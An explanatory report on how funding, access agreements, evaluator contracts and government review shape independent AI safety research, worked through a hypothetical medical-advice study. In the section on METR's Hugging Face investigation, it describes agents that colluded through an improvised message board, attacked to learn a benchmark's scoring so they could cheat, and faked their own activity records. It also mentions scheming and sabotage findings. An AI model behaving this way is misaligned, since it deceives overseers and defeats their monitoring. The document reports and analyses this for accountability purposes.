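Anthropic apologised and reversed the secrecy within about a day. Requests that trigger the restriction now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to a company statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said it chose hidden safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and launch sooner. Visible safeguards are easier to probe, so they take longer to get right. A visible refusal is still far better for researchers than a secretly worse answer, because they can count refusals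 and report them.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone that day. The fundamental research exclusion would not have helped a university group, because it protects the group's own results and does not oblige a company to supply a model.

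Access returned on 1 July with a new safeguard that blocked harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models had remained available throughout.

If the professor had chosen Fable 5 for the medical-advice study and begun collecting 200 answers a day on 10 June, she would have had about 600 answers when access ended. She would have collected the other 1,400 in July from a model with different safeguards. To check whether the different safeguards affected the answers, she could ask the July model the first 600 questions too. The computing would cost very little, but her doctors would need another 60 hours to grade the new answers.

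She would also have to record which model produced each answer, because Fable's biology safeguards could send some medical questions to Opus 4.8. If Opus produced 100 of the 2,000 answers and 10 of those were dangerous, Fable's own rate would be 50 in 1,900, or 2.6%. She could report that alongside the 3% rate for the whole system. If her questions came from real patients, her ethics board would need to know that Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days.

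Academics get access to some models late. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, in June 2026 OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. A professor outside that group could not have tested the model during the preview, when a warning might have been most useful.

Open models are more dependable, because a group that has downloaded one can keep using the same version for years. This suits a doctoral student studying why chatbots give dangerous medical advice. A student who has to use a particular company's chatbot should save every answer with its date and model version. A 19-day interruption would hardly matter to a tenured professor, but it could make a student miss the last conference deadline before her funding ends.

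## Keeping research independent at a nonprofit

A nonprofit doesn't have to sell a chatbot or help doctoral students graduate. If the researcher takes the medical-advice study to one, and her two doctors charge $150 an hour, their 200 hours of work will cost $30,000. A director who likes the idea could approve it the same afternoon if the group has $30,000 that its funders allow it to spend on such a study. Funders therefore mostly influence what a nonprofit studies. If the researcher also wants something the chatbot's maker has not released, such as its original test questions, the nonprofit will have to sign an agreement with the company. Companies mostly influence what a nonprofit can publish about their models.

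### How funders steer without giving orders

A funder can usually influence what a research group studies by announcing what it will pay for and inviting applications. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is among the largest private funders of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical work. Open Philanthropy's staff drew up a list of research areas with their technical advisers and encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply. Such newcomers will probably treat the list as a guide to the whole field.

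Calls for proposals also influence the size and length of projects. In its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, offered grants in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to $5 million or more. Both tiers were for projects lasting one to three years, so a researcher with a five-year project had to shorten it or apply twice.

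The medical-advice study would be hard to fund through some of these calls. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which had a January 2026 deadline, asked for work that helps mitigate catastrophic risks. A more promising call opened in June 2026. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million on making sure that AI improves health and wellbeing, particularly for people in low- and middle-income countries. It did not want proposals to build new medical AI tools, which suits a researcher who only wants to test one.

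To fit that call, she might keep 1,000 of her questions and replace the rest with 1,000 that patients in Kenya would ask, with Kenyan doctors grading the answers. The 1,000 original questions would still be enough to check the company's figure, since she would expect 10 dangerous answers if the rate were 1% and 30 if it were 3%. The change might well improve the study. But nobody at Coefficient Giving would have asked her to make it, and she might never have thought of Kenya without the call.

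Some influence comes through personal contact. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, offers placements with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. Participants may talk to potential grantees to interest them in neglected work and draft a section of a future funding call with a mentor's guidance, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A nonprofit's director can turn down a suggestion from a funder's staff, but will find it hard to treat the suggestion as just another opinion if the same team will decide on the next grant.

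Applicants also try to guess what a funder wants, and the funder's priorities may change in the meantime. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for a call on AI and forecasting on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than planned, according to its *Request for Proposals*. It continued to review the proposals it had already received. An applicant who had changed a research plan to suit the call might therefore have given up the original plan without getting a grant.

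Restricted grants and renewal dates affect groups that already have money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more to Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave it a restricted grant of $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. Most of Coefficient's other grants to Epoch were general support, which arrived each April from 2023 to 2025. The amount fell by 40% to $4.1 million in 2024, then doubled in 2025. This need not reflect a change in the funder's opinion of Epoch, since the grants may have covered periods of different lengths. Still, anyone planning Epoch's research in those winters must have been thinking about the next April grant.

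### What happens when the main grant ends

Suppose a research group spends $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month. It gets 70% of this from one funder and 30% from small donors, and it has nine months of spending, or $2.25 million, in reserve. If the main grant ends, the small donors still provide $75,000 a month. The group has to draw the other $175,000 a month from its reserves, which will last almost 13 months.

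That calculation holds only if the group may spend its reserves on anything. If $1.2 million of them is the unspent part of a restricted grant that the funder wants back, the remaining $1.05 million would last only six months. If a new funder also takes six months to go from first conversation to first payment, the director has to start looking on the day the bad news arrives.

| Situation | Missing each month | Reserves last |
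|---|---|---|
| Main grant ends, all reserves are general support | $175,000 | 13 months |
| Main grant ends, $1.2 million of reserves has to go back | $175,000 | 6 months |
| Main grant ends, all reserves are general support, group cuts spending by a quarter | $112,500 | 20 months |
| Two funders give 40% and 30%, and the larger one leaves | $100,000 | 22 months |
| Two funders give 40% and 30%, and both leave | $175,000 | 13 months |

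In this example, a second funder adds more than nine months, but only if it decides independently. If it takes advice from the first funder's staff, or treats the first funder's departure as a sign that something is wrong, the group is no safer than it was with one funder.

General support is useful long before a crisis. Thirty thousand dollars is 1% of this group's budget, and a director with general support can spend it on the medical-advice study without asking anyone. If every dollar were tied to a specific project, she would have to persuade a funder to amend a grant, or fit the doctors' time into an unrelated project and hope nobody objected.

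A job candidate at a nonprofit can therefore ask what share of its income comes from its largest funder, how much of its reserve is unrestricted and when its main grant is up for renewal. If the director answers with a single number of months, they should be able to say which row above it describes.

### Whether a few funders narrow the field

Funders can know things that individual researchers don't. A funder who reads 200 proposals will notice if 40 are about getting past chatbots' safeguards and none is about what happens when a company's monitoring system fails. Researchers also sometimes choose topics for bad reasons, such as having already built the software for them. A funder who suggests neglected work to a good group may improve its agenda, and groups may be grateful for a warning that they are about to duplicate each other's studies.

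The opposing argument is that funders with similar judgement can shut out unusual projects even if that judgement is good. Suppose an unusual project has a 30% chance with any given funder. If three funders decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 66%. If all three follow the same adviser, the chance is only 30%. This most affects projects on which reasonable people disagree, which in a young field include many of the interesting ones. Funders also rarely find out about good projects that people never proposed.

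Epoch shows how concentrated a nonprofit's funding can be. It lists $50.1 million in large donations with stated amounts between June 2022 and October 2026, and Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%. A single grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million. Epoch depends heavily on this one funder, but it can choose most of its own work because Coefficient Giving tied only $3.4 million of its total to named purposes. This arrangement is good for Epoch as long as the funding continues. The 96% excludes small donations and contract income, and it may be unusually high for the field.

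Contract money comes from clients with their own interests. Epoch AI's clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of which build models that Epoch writes about. Epoch says that before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and whether the work will be public. It sometimes accepts work that won't be public, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects.

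More funders are entering the field, and they don't all want the same kind of research. In October 2025, a coalition of philanthropies called Humanity AI committed $500 million over five years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI — Total Funding Raised*. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, about the annual rate at which Open Philanthropy planned to spend its $40 million. A researcher with an unusual proposal could benefit more from a new funder with different interests than from a larger budget at an existing one.

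### Government money for LawZero

Bengio has urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs, and LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, is one place they could go. It started in June 2025 with $30 million from donors. By August it had raised more than $35 million, including a grant of undisclosed size from the Gates Foundation to help develop new benchmarks and algorithms (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*).

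In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. LawZero could not yet say how much it was asking for. *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a short news summary from The Gentle Light, cites an unnamed source who said more than $100 million was under discussion. If that figure is in Canadian dollars and the deal goes through, the government would provide roughly two-thirds of the combined total, close to the 70% in the example above.

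A letter of intent does not guarantee a grant, and government money raises different concerns from a philanthropist's. Canadian federal funding agreements normally specify which costs the money may cover and let officials audit the spending. A government may also want jobs and inventions to stay in the country, and an election can replace the minister who supported the project. But the Canadian government has no obvious reason to share Californian philanthropists' preferences, so it could fund work they would turn down. LawZero is building an AI system, with no memory or goals, to act as a check on other models. The project commits a lot of money to one approach and is too expensive for most donors.

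Government money does not always bring in new people to judge research, though. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) joined a British programme that offered alignment researchers computing power and grants of up to $1.8 million. The programme's advisory board includes Bengio. It is reasonable to ask a leading expert for advice, but a researcher who disagrees with him might have hoped that a government programme would look beyond the field's usual advisers.

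### What outside evaluators sign

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test companies' models. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo, a British group, studies whether models deceive the people who use or train them. Evaluators need the company's permission to test an unreleased model or read a model's unedited reasoning, and the company usually wants to see the report before it is published.

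OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the contracts. One excerpt lets the assessor publish research only if it is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and the assessor's own findings from that model. Another, less restrictive excerpt exempts academic work based on a generally available version from the duty of confidentiality, and ends that duty after two years for anything that is not a trade secret.

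OpenAI says it reviews these reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy is sensible, but it gives a company more grounds to object, because a disagreement about whether a model is dangerous can easily become a disagreement about accuracy. METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, an earlier model, both passed this review. Apollo found that o1 sometimes schemed against its developers in test scenarios, so the review doesn't block all unfavorable findings.

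OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors with money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. That promise addresses direct payment for favorable findings, but an assessor who relies on this income still needs OpenAI to invite them back.

METR takes no money from AI companies. According to METR, it also refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, many of whom are rich and worried about AI. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with some support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. AI companies do give it large amounts of free computing for its evaluations and other research. This arrangement leaves METR much more independent than taking fees would, but it still depends on the companies for access.

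METR (2026) was unusually frank about OpenAI's control over what it could publish when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It disclosed in the first lines of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR's staff had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and they said the review had not changed their conclusions or tone. They could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

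An informal understanding is useful, but new lawyers may not honor it. If the medical-advice researcher's nonprofit wants to test the next version of the chatbot before release, it should ask for the kind of clause a university would want, which gives the company a short review but no veto. If the company will sign only something like the stricter OpenAI excerpt, the researcher could decline early access, wait for the launch and run her 2,000 questions from a customer account. She would lose the chance to warn patients before the launch, but the company would have no contractual right to approve her paper.

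METR had already got better terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The four companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft a week before publication for information only. They could, however, redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

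Companies could also leave the project silently before they had approved the release of any non-public information, which could distort the results even if nobody edited the report. If six companies had joined and the two with the most alarming findings had left, readers would have seen only the less alarming findings of the other four. There is no sign that this happened, but under the terms readers would not have known if it had.

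METR also acknowledged that it left out certain unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary caution, but readers deciding which company to trust would have liked the comparisons.

In another arrangement, the company writes the report and an outside evaluator judges the redactions. Anthropic showed METR an unredacted version of its own report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found all five redactions broadly reasonable, but said that one labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of another redacted passage with little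 harm to itself. It agreed that the overall risk was very low but criticised the evidence on two major points. It withdrew or softened a few objections because Anthropic answered them privately, and readers have to take METR's word that the answers were good.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these arrangements with a much more embarrassing subject than a routine evaluation. OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires agents to break into software through a specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

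METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover, and the two sides settled on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. This gave the company a chance to share the blame, but it was a good question. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken in the required way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks.

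The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. METR had argued in late July that independent investigators should look for such root causes, and that a full investigation might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August report describes in detail what the agents did, but readers can learn very little from it about whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

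The investigators worked from data that the company had selected. They started with about 80 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

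OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set of records, chosen by a simple search they could understand. With about 1,300 records, they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. They discovered only at this stage that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own records, and eventually found such entries in about 7% of the records. If they had published after the second visit, they would have missed this. The company deserves credit for reopening the data, which nothing in the published terms obliged it to do.

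OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They marked the paraphrases and many of the cuts.

The report's notice about redactions is valuable, but it covers only missing information. The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, whereas METR said it had made no such changes to the tone of its June evaluation. The investigators received four rounds of feedback or redactions between 2 and 24 August. Some of the edits surely made the report clearer, but readers can't tell whether others made it milder, because only the two organisations have the earlier drafts.

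The investigators also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stood by their conclusions. Any evaluator that relies on voluntary access faces this problem, however honest its staff are.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly because no human could read that many records in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had itself taken part in the attack. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A rival company's model might have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let its confidential data outside the company.

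Despite these limits, the report made OpenAI look bad in considerable detail, and OpenAI allowed its publication on the same day as its own account. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report by Wijk and colleagues blamed the company for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that American crash investigators get. An airline can't end those investigators' access because it dislikes a draft, since they work for a federal agency with legal powers that a nonprofit can't gain through negotiation.

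### Secrecy that a nonprofit chooses

Nonprofits also choose to keep some information secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its non-public information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. This protects the access METR depends on, but it also means colleagues outside the project can't point out mistakes in the work.

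The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, was among the first to work on AI safety. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would stay private unless staff specifically decided to release it. No company or funder had demanded this. MIRI feared that some of its ideas might help people build powerful AI sooner, and thought its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each new idea was safe to share.

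The policy made MIRI hard to judge, so donors had to rely on their trust in the staff and on the theoretical work it still published. In December 2020 MIRI announced that its leaders no longer had enough hope in its main private research programme to keep focusing on it. By January 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since MIRI had chosen extremely hard problems and most attempts at them would probably fail even if done openly. But outside critics had no chance to find flaws early, and other researchers learned little about what MIRI had tried and why it didn't work. A later group could spend years on the same failed approach. If MIRI had set a date for reconsidering whether to publish each result, it could have kept dangerous ideas private and still released the harmless failures.

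Even in the medical-advice study, some of the questions are worth withholding for a while. If the researcher publishes all 2,000, the company can train its next chatbot on them, and the chatbot may do well on her test without giving patients better advice. She could publish the results for all the questions but only half of the questions themselves. If next year's version gives dangerous answers to 1% of the published half and 3% of the private half, she will have good reason to suspect that the company improved the chatbot's answers to the published questions without improving its advice to patients.

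## Getting unclassified research released by a government institute

A government institute doesn't have to please donors, and companies may show it things they would never show a nonprofit. But if the medical-advice researcher joins one, politicians decide what the institute is for, and she needs approval to release anything she writes at work, even if it isn't classified.

### Who decides what the institutes study

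Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it in 2023 without passing a law, so they can change its purpose with an announcement. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 models in about two years.

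The American institute began inside NIST, which answers to the commerce secretary, a political appointee. Congress has given NIST a few AI tasks by law, such as producing a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. The secretary can't abolish those tasks but has a lot of influence over how many people work on them.

Other agencies also have a say. The American institute chaired a taskforce that included the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories. NIST announced that the members would jointly develop tests and assess national security risks. An agency that lends biologists or secure computers for testing can probably influence which tests come first.

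Companies influence what a government institute studies through the access they give it. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without any guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. The joint work concentrated on biological misuse. A researcher at the institute who wanted to ask the same models about patients' symptoms would have had to check whether the agreement covered that.

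Researchers can propose projects within these limits. A proposal probably does best if it fits the minister's priorities and uses a model the institute can already test.

### The 2025 renamings

Both bodies were called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In February that year the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included testing for national-security risks, assessing foreign models and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

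Tests for dangerous capabilities continued after both changes, and the American taskforce had been working on national security before the name changed. Research on social harms did worse. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework, according to The Decoder.

The medical-advice study now suits neither institute very well. It would fit better if the researcher asked whether an attacker could secretly make the chatbot give other people dangerous advice. That is a good security question, but patients wouldn't learn from the answer how often the chatbot gets their ordinary questions wrong.

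### From draft to sign-off at NIST

NIST publishes its review procedure in unusual detail. It reviews every scientific or technical manuscript with at least one NIST author before submission to a publisher.

1. The author tells any outside co-authors about the review and enters the draft in an internal system that shows who the reviewers are and how far it has got.
2. The author's group leader reads it.
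3. Two technical reviewers read it.
4. The division chief reads it.
5. A member of the Editorial Review Board, known as the paper's sponsor, reads it.
6. The board's chair does a quick final check and approves the release.

If the board refuses a paper, it has to recommend changes that would lead to approval. According to NIST's *Summary Report on Scientific Integrity*, from about 2011, an author who disagrees can talk to the chair and, if that fails, appeal through the head of her part of NIST to NIST's director. NIST has since changed its review policy, so a new employee may want to ask for the current version. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy*, by Fung, Hall and colleagues, describes a survey designed to find out whether staff understood the changes.

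NIST requires authors to report the uncertainty of every measurement. This would improve the medical-advice paper, because the researcher would have to report that 3% of answers were dangerous, with a range of roughly 2.3% to 3.8% to allow for chance.

The other rule is a bigger obstacle. NIST does not evaluate commercial products except under a formal agreement, and it tells authors to avoid product names where they can. The researcher would need somebody to sign an agreement, most likely the company whose figure she doubts. Even then, the paper might refer only to "a commercial chatbot", which would be little help to a patient deciding whether to trust a particular one. The rule evidently has exceptions. In autumn 2025, after the White House had told it to study Chinese models, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and there is no sign that DeepSeek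 agreed to this.

### Legal, policy and company checks

The Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008) divides what staff write at work into two categories. A "fundamental research communication" reports the kind of scientific result that researchers normally publish. Officials may not approve or refuse it because of what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. Everything else, including press releases, is an "official communication". The public affairs office must approve official communications meant for the media and should also see any others that are controversial. Its staff may help present scientific work but may not alter the substance.

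A paper loses the stronger protection if it discusses policy or contains a company's confidential information. The author's supervisor decides which category applies. If the medical-advice researcher ends her paper with a sentence recommending that companies publish their error rates, her supervisor could treat the whole paper as an official communication. She would do better to leave out the recommendation, since readers can infer it from the 3% figure.

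The company's comments matter most when they concern confidential information. If the company supplied its original test questions, it may ask her to remove them from the paper, which also helps keep the paper in the protected category. She should check the agreement with the company before she starts work. Under the older NIST rules, a senior manager had to approve any term that limited publication or delayed it by more than three months after the technical work ended.

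PEER, a group that supports government employees who raise concerns, complained that the order did not define "policy, budget, or management implications" and that appeals stay inside the department.

Britain's institute does not seem to publish a comparable list of reviewers. In early 2024 it said it would publish some of its test results but withhold proprietary or security-sensitive details. Someone considering a job there should ask who gives final approval, whether the minister's office sees drafts and how long companies get to comment.

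### The British report on OpenAI's Astra models

Britain's AI Security Institute can publish quickly. On 1 December 2026 it released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report on how well the two models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra only in November. According to the report, the network had gone through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in.

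Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Shanklin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected its test to last "for a lot longer".

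The institute also disclosed the weaknesses of its experiment. It had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A press office that only wanted a dramatic story would have been tempted to leave out the setup error.

The AI Security Institute also compares companies' models by name. In an earlier test with a 32-step attack, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its chart also included OpenAI's GPT-5.4. METR, which depends on companies' goodwill, had tried not to invite such comparisons. The British institute also needs companies to give it models without safeguards, but they may find it harder to refuse a government than METR.

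Still, the Astra report was fairly easy for everybody to accept. It supported OpenAI's own decision to rate the models' hacking ability "Critical", and it gave the government a reason to tell businesses to fix their networks. The medical-advice paper, however, would contradict a figure the company had published. The Astra report is good evidence that the institute can release specific, alarming results within weeks, but weaker evidence that it would release the medical-advice paper.

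### The NIST report that never came out

NIST did not release the report on its late 2024 red-teaming exercise, in which participants described the weaknesses they found and how they exploited them. In *unofficial publication*, one participant pointed out that the report was due in January 2025, just as the administration changed, and told readers to draw their own conclusions. The public learned of the unreleased report from WIRED in August 2025.

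WIRED's sources blamed fear of a clash with the incoming administration, and a former NIST employee compared the situation to the past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The Decoder reported that the Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, so there is no official explanation.

A change of government can delay a report even if no one wants to suppress it, because the officials who would have approved it may be leaving and their replacements may want to read it first. But that would explain a delay of a few months much better than it explains why the report was still unpublished in September.

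If WIRED's sources were right, the first report's main problem was its timing. Its subject doesn't seem to have been forbidden, since the new administration's AI plan called for the same kind of red-teaming. According to its research blog, CAISI later published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about an exercise it ran with the security company Gray Swan and others.

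Outsiders who join a government exercise can partly protect themselves by asking for written permission to publish their own methods if the official report has not appeared within, say, six months. Companies whose systems they attacked would still need time to fix the flaws.

### Scientific integrity policies

A scientific integrity policy sets standards for honest research and, in some versions, forbids officials to interfere with it. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) was a strong version that prohibited censorship, suppression and unreasonable delay. It allowed political appointees to set research priorities, provided they did not use that power to suppress findings. It therefore protected publication much more than the choice of what to study. The policy was in force when the red-teaming report stalled, so even strong wording may not get a paper released.

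In May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an order that temporarily restored the scientific integrity policies of January 2021. NIST therefore went back to its *Scientific Integrity Program* (2019), which supported "unfettered communication" of results, but only within Commerce Department policy. NIST then began rewriting its programme to fit the order's nine principles, according to SPARC's *GSS Policy Brief* (2025).

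The principles listed in the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) include reproducibility, unbiased peer review and acceptance of negative results. Few scientists would object to these, and the main criticism concerns enforcement. FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies, objected in *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) that the order did nothing to prevent political interference before publication and let a political appointee decide which findings needed correction. Barbati-Dajches argued in *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (2026) that the order had weakened protections across the government.

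The order requires agencies to publish, in good time, the data and analysis behind science that will clearly affect important public or private decisions. The medical-advice researcher could argue that her result qualifies, but the duty applies only as far as is practicable, and nobody can enforce the order in court.

The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) dropped the ban on political interference in August, but it still prohibits falsification, which includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. An official who made the researcher delete the 3% and publish the rest might therefore break the rule, but an official who never released the paper probably would not.

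A complaint under the new policy can also take 171 days. The integrity officer has 14 days to assess it, a committee of five employees has 120 days to investigate and 30 more to report, and the officer then has seven days to decide. Parts of the department with their own procedures, as NIST has had, may handle complaints themselves.

But the new policy leaves the 2008 communications order in place, so officials are still not allowed to reject a fundamental research paper because of its policy implications.

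### Freedom of information and civil service rules

Anyone can ask the American government for an unpublished report under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies can refuse to release drafts and internal advice under one exemption and companies' confidential information under another. The 2025 order makes it harder for agencies to use the first exemption to withhold scientific models behind influential findings. That helps someone seeking the code behind a government forecast more than someone seeking a stalled paper. A request may still produce emails that show when the authors finished and who delayed the report.

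Britain's Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for commercial interests and for information that a public body already intends to publish. An official can therefore refuse a request for a delayed paper by saying that publication is planned. The requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order the paper's release if the delay is unreasonable.

The British Civil Service Code requires officials to present facts honestly and lets them take a complaint to the independent Civil Service Commission. It would support a researcher who refused to report a finding of 3% as 1%. But it also forbids her to disclose official information without authority, so it gives her no right to publish the 3% figure herself.

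American whistleblower law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Dangerous medical advice fits this description much better than it fits the catastrophes covered by California's SB 53. The law can also protect scientists who challenge censorship of their work. It does not protect public disclosure of information that another law keeps confidential, which may include a company's trade secrets, and stricter rules apply to secret material. Employees have broader protection when they report to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. They also have a legal right to give information to Congress. These protections do not require the institute to publish the paper.

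### When a paper gets stuck

An author at the institute may find it hard to tell a stuck paper from a slow one. NIST's system shows the same reviewer's name week after week. The reviewer may have no questions about the method but want to wait for a policy announcement, or wonder whether the paper has to mention companies at all. The author can compare it with papers that colleagues submitted in the same month. If theirs took three weeks and hers has taken ten, a general backlog probably isn't the cause.

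Delay is especially hard to fight because the 2008 order gives authors a right to appeal a decision, and if nobody refuses the paper, there may be nothing to appeal. The order requires timely approval but sets no number of days for research done at work. It makes sense for the author to ask in writing for a decision by a particular date. If the paper is refused, the official has to give reasons within two business days of a request, and the author has 45 days to appeal. The ruling should then come within two business days of the appeal.

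| Route | What it might achieve | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Removing policy advice or company secrets | Release of the main result | The paper may lose the product's name |
| Appeal to the unit's senior career official | Reversal of a refusal | She needs a refusal first |
| Scientific integrity complaint | Correction of altered or omitted results | It may not cover delay, and can take 171 days |
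| Inspector general, Special Counsel or Congress | Outside attention and protection from retaliation | They may not get the paper published |
| A separate study in her own time | Publication as a private person | She can't use government time, equipment or restricted data |

When an employee writes privately about her field, the department may spend no more than 14 days reviewing the work, and it checks only for restricted information, ethics violations and personal views that readers could mistake for the department's. The researcher could write 500 new questions at home and pay two doctors $7,500 to grade the answers. But a government ethics lawyer should first confirm that the study is separate from her job, because her supervisor may see it as official work.

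These routes are less useful against an institute-wide pause, like the June 2026 pause on CAISI's public reports. An author could argue that officials were holding back research for policy reasons. The officials could reply that they had postponed the reports rather than refused to release them, or that evaluations of named companies' models were official communications anyway.

An outside partner offers better protection if the researcher arranges the partnership before the study begins. She could split the 2,000 questions with a university professor, who would collect and grade 1,000 answers independently and keep the right to publish them alone. If the institute held up the joint paper, the professor could still publish those 1,000 answers, which would be enough to check the company's figure.

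## Working with classified information

A university partner can help get a stalled paper published only if the work is unclassified. Suppose the medical-advice researcher's institute gives her a classified intelligence report about how a hostile state tampers with chatbots. She could go to prison for showing it to the professor or publishing anything that reveals its contents.

### How a result becomes secret

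In the United States, only certain officials can classify new information. The president gives this power to the heads of some agencies, who can pass it on to senior staff. Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, the official has to judge how badly disclosure could harm national security. Information is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, and most routine government work is Official.

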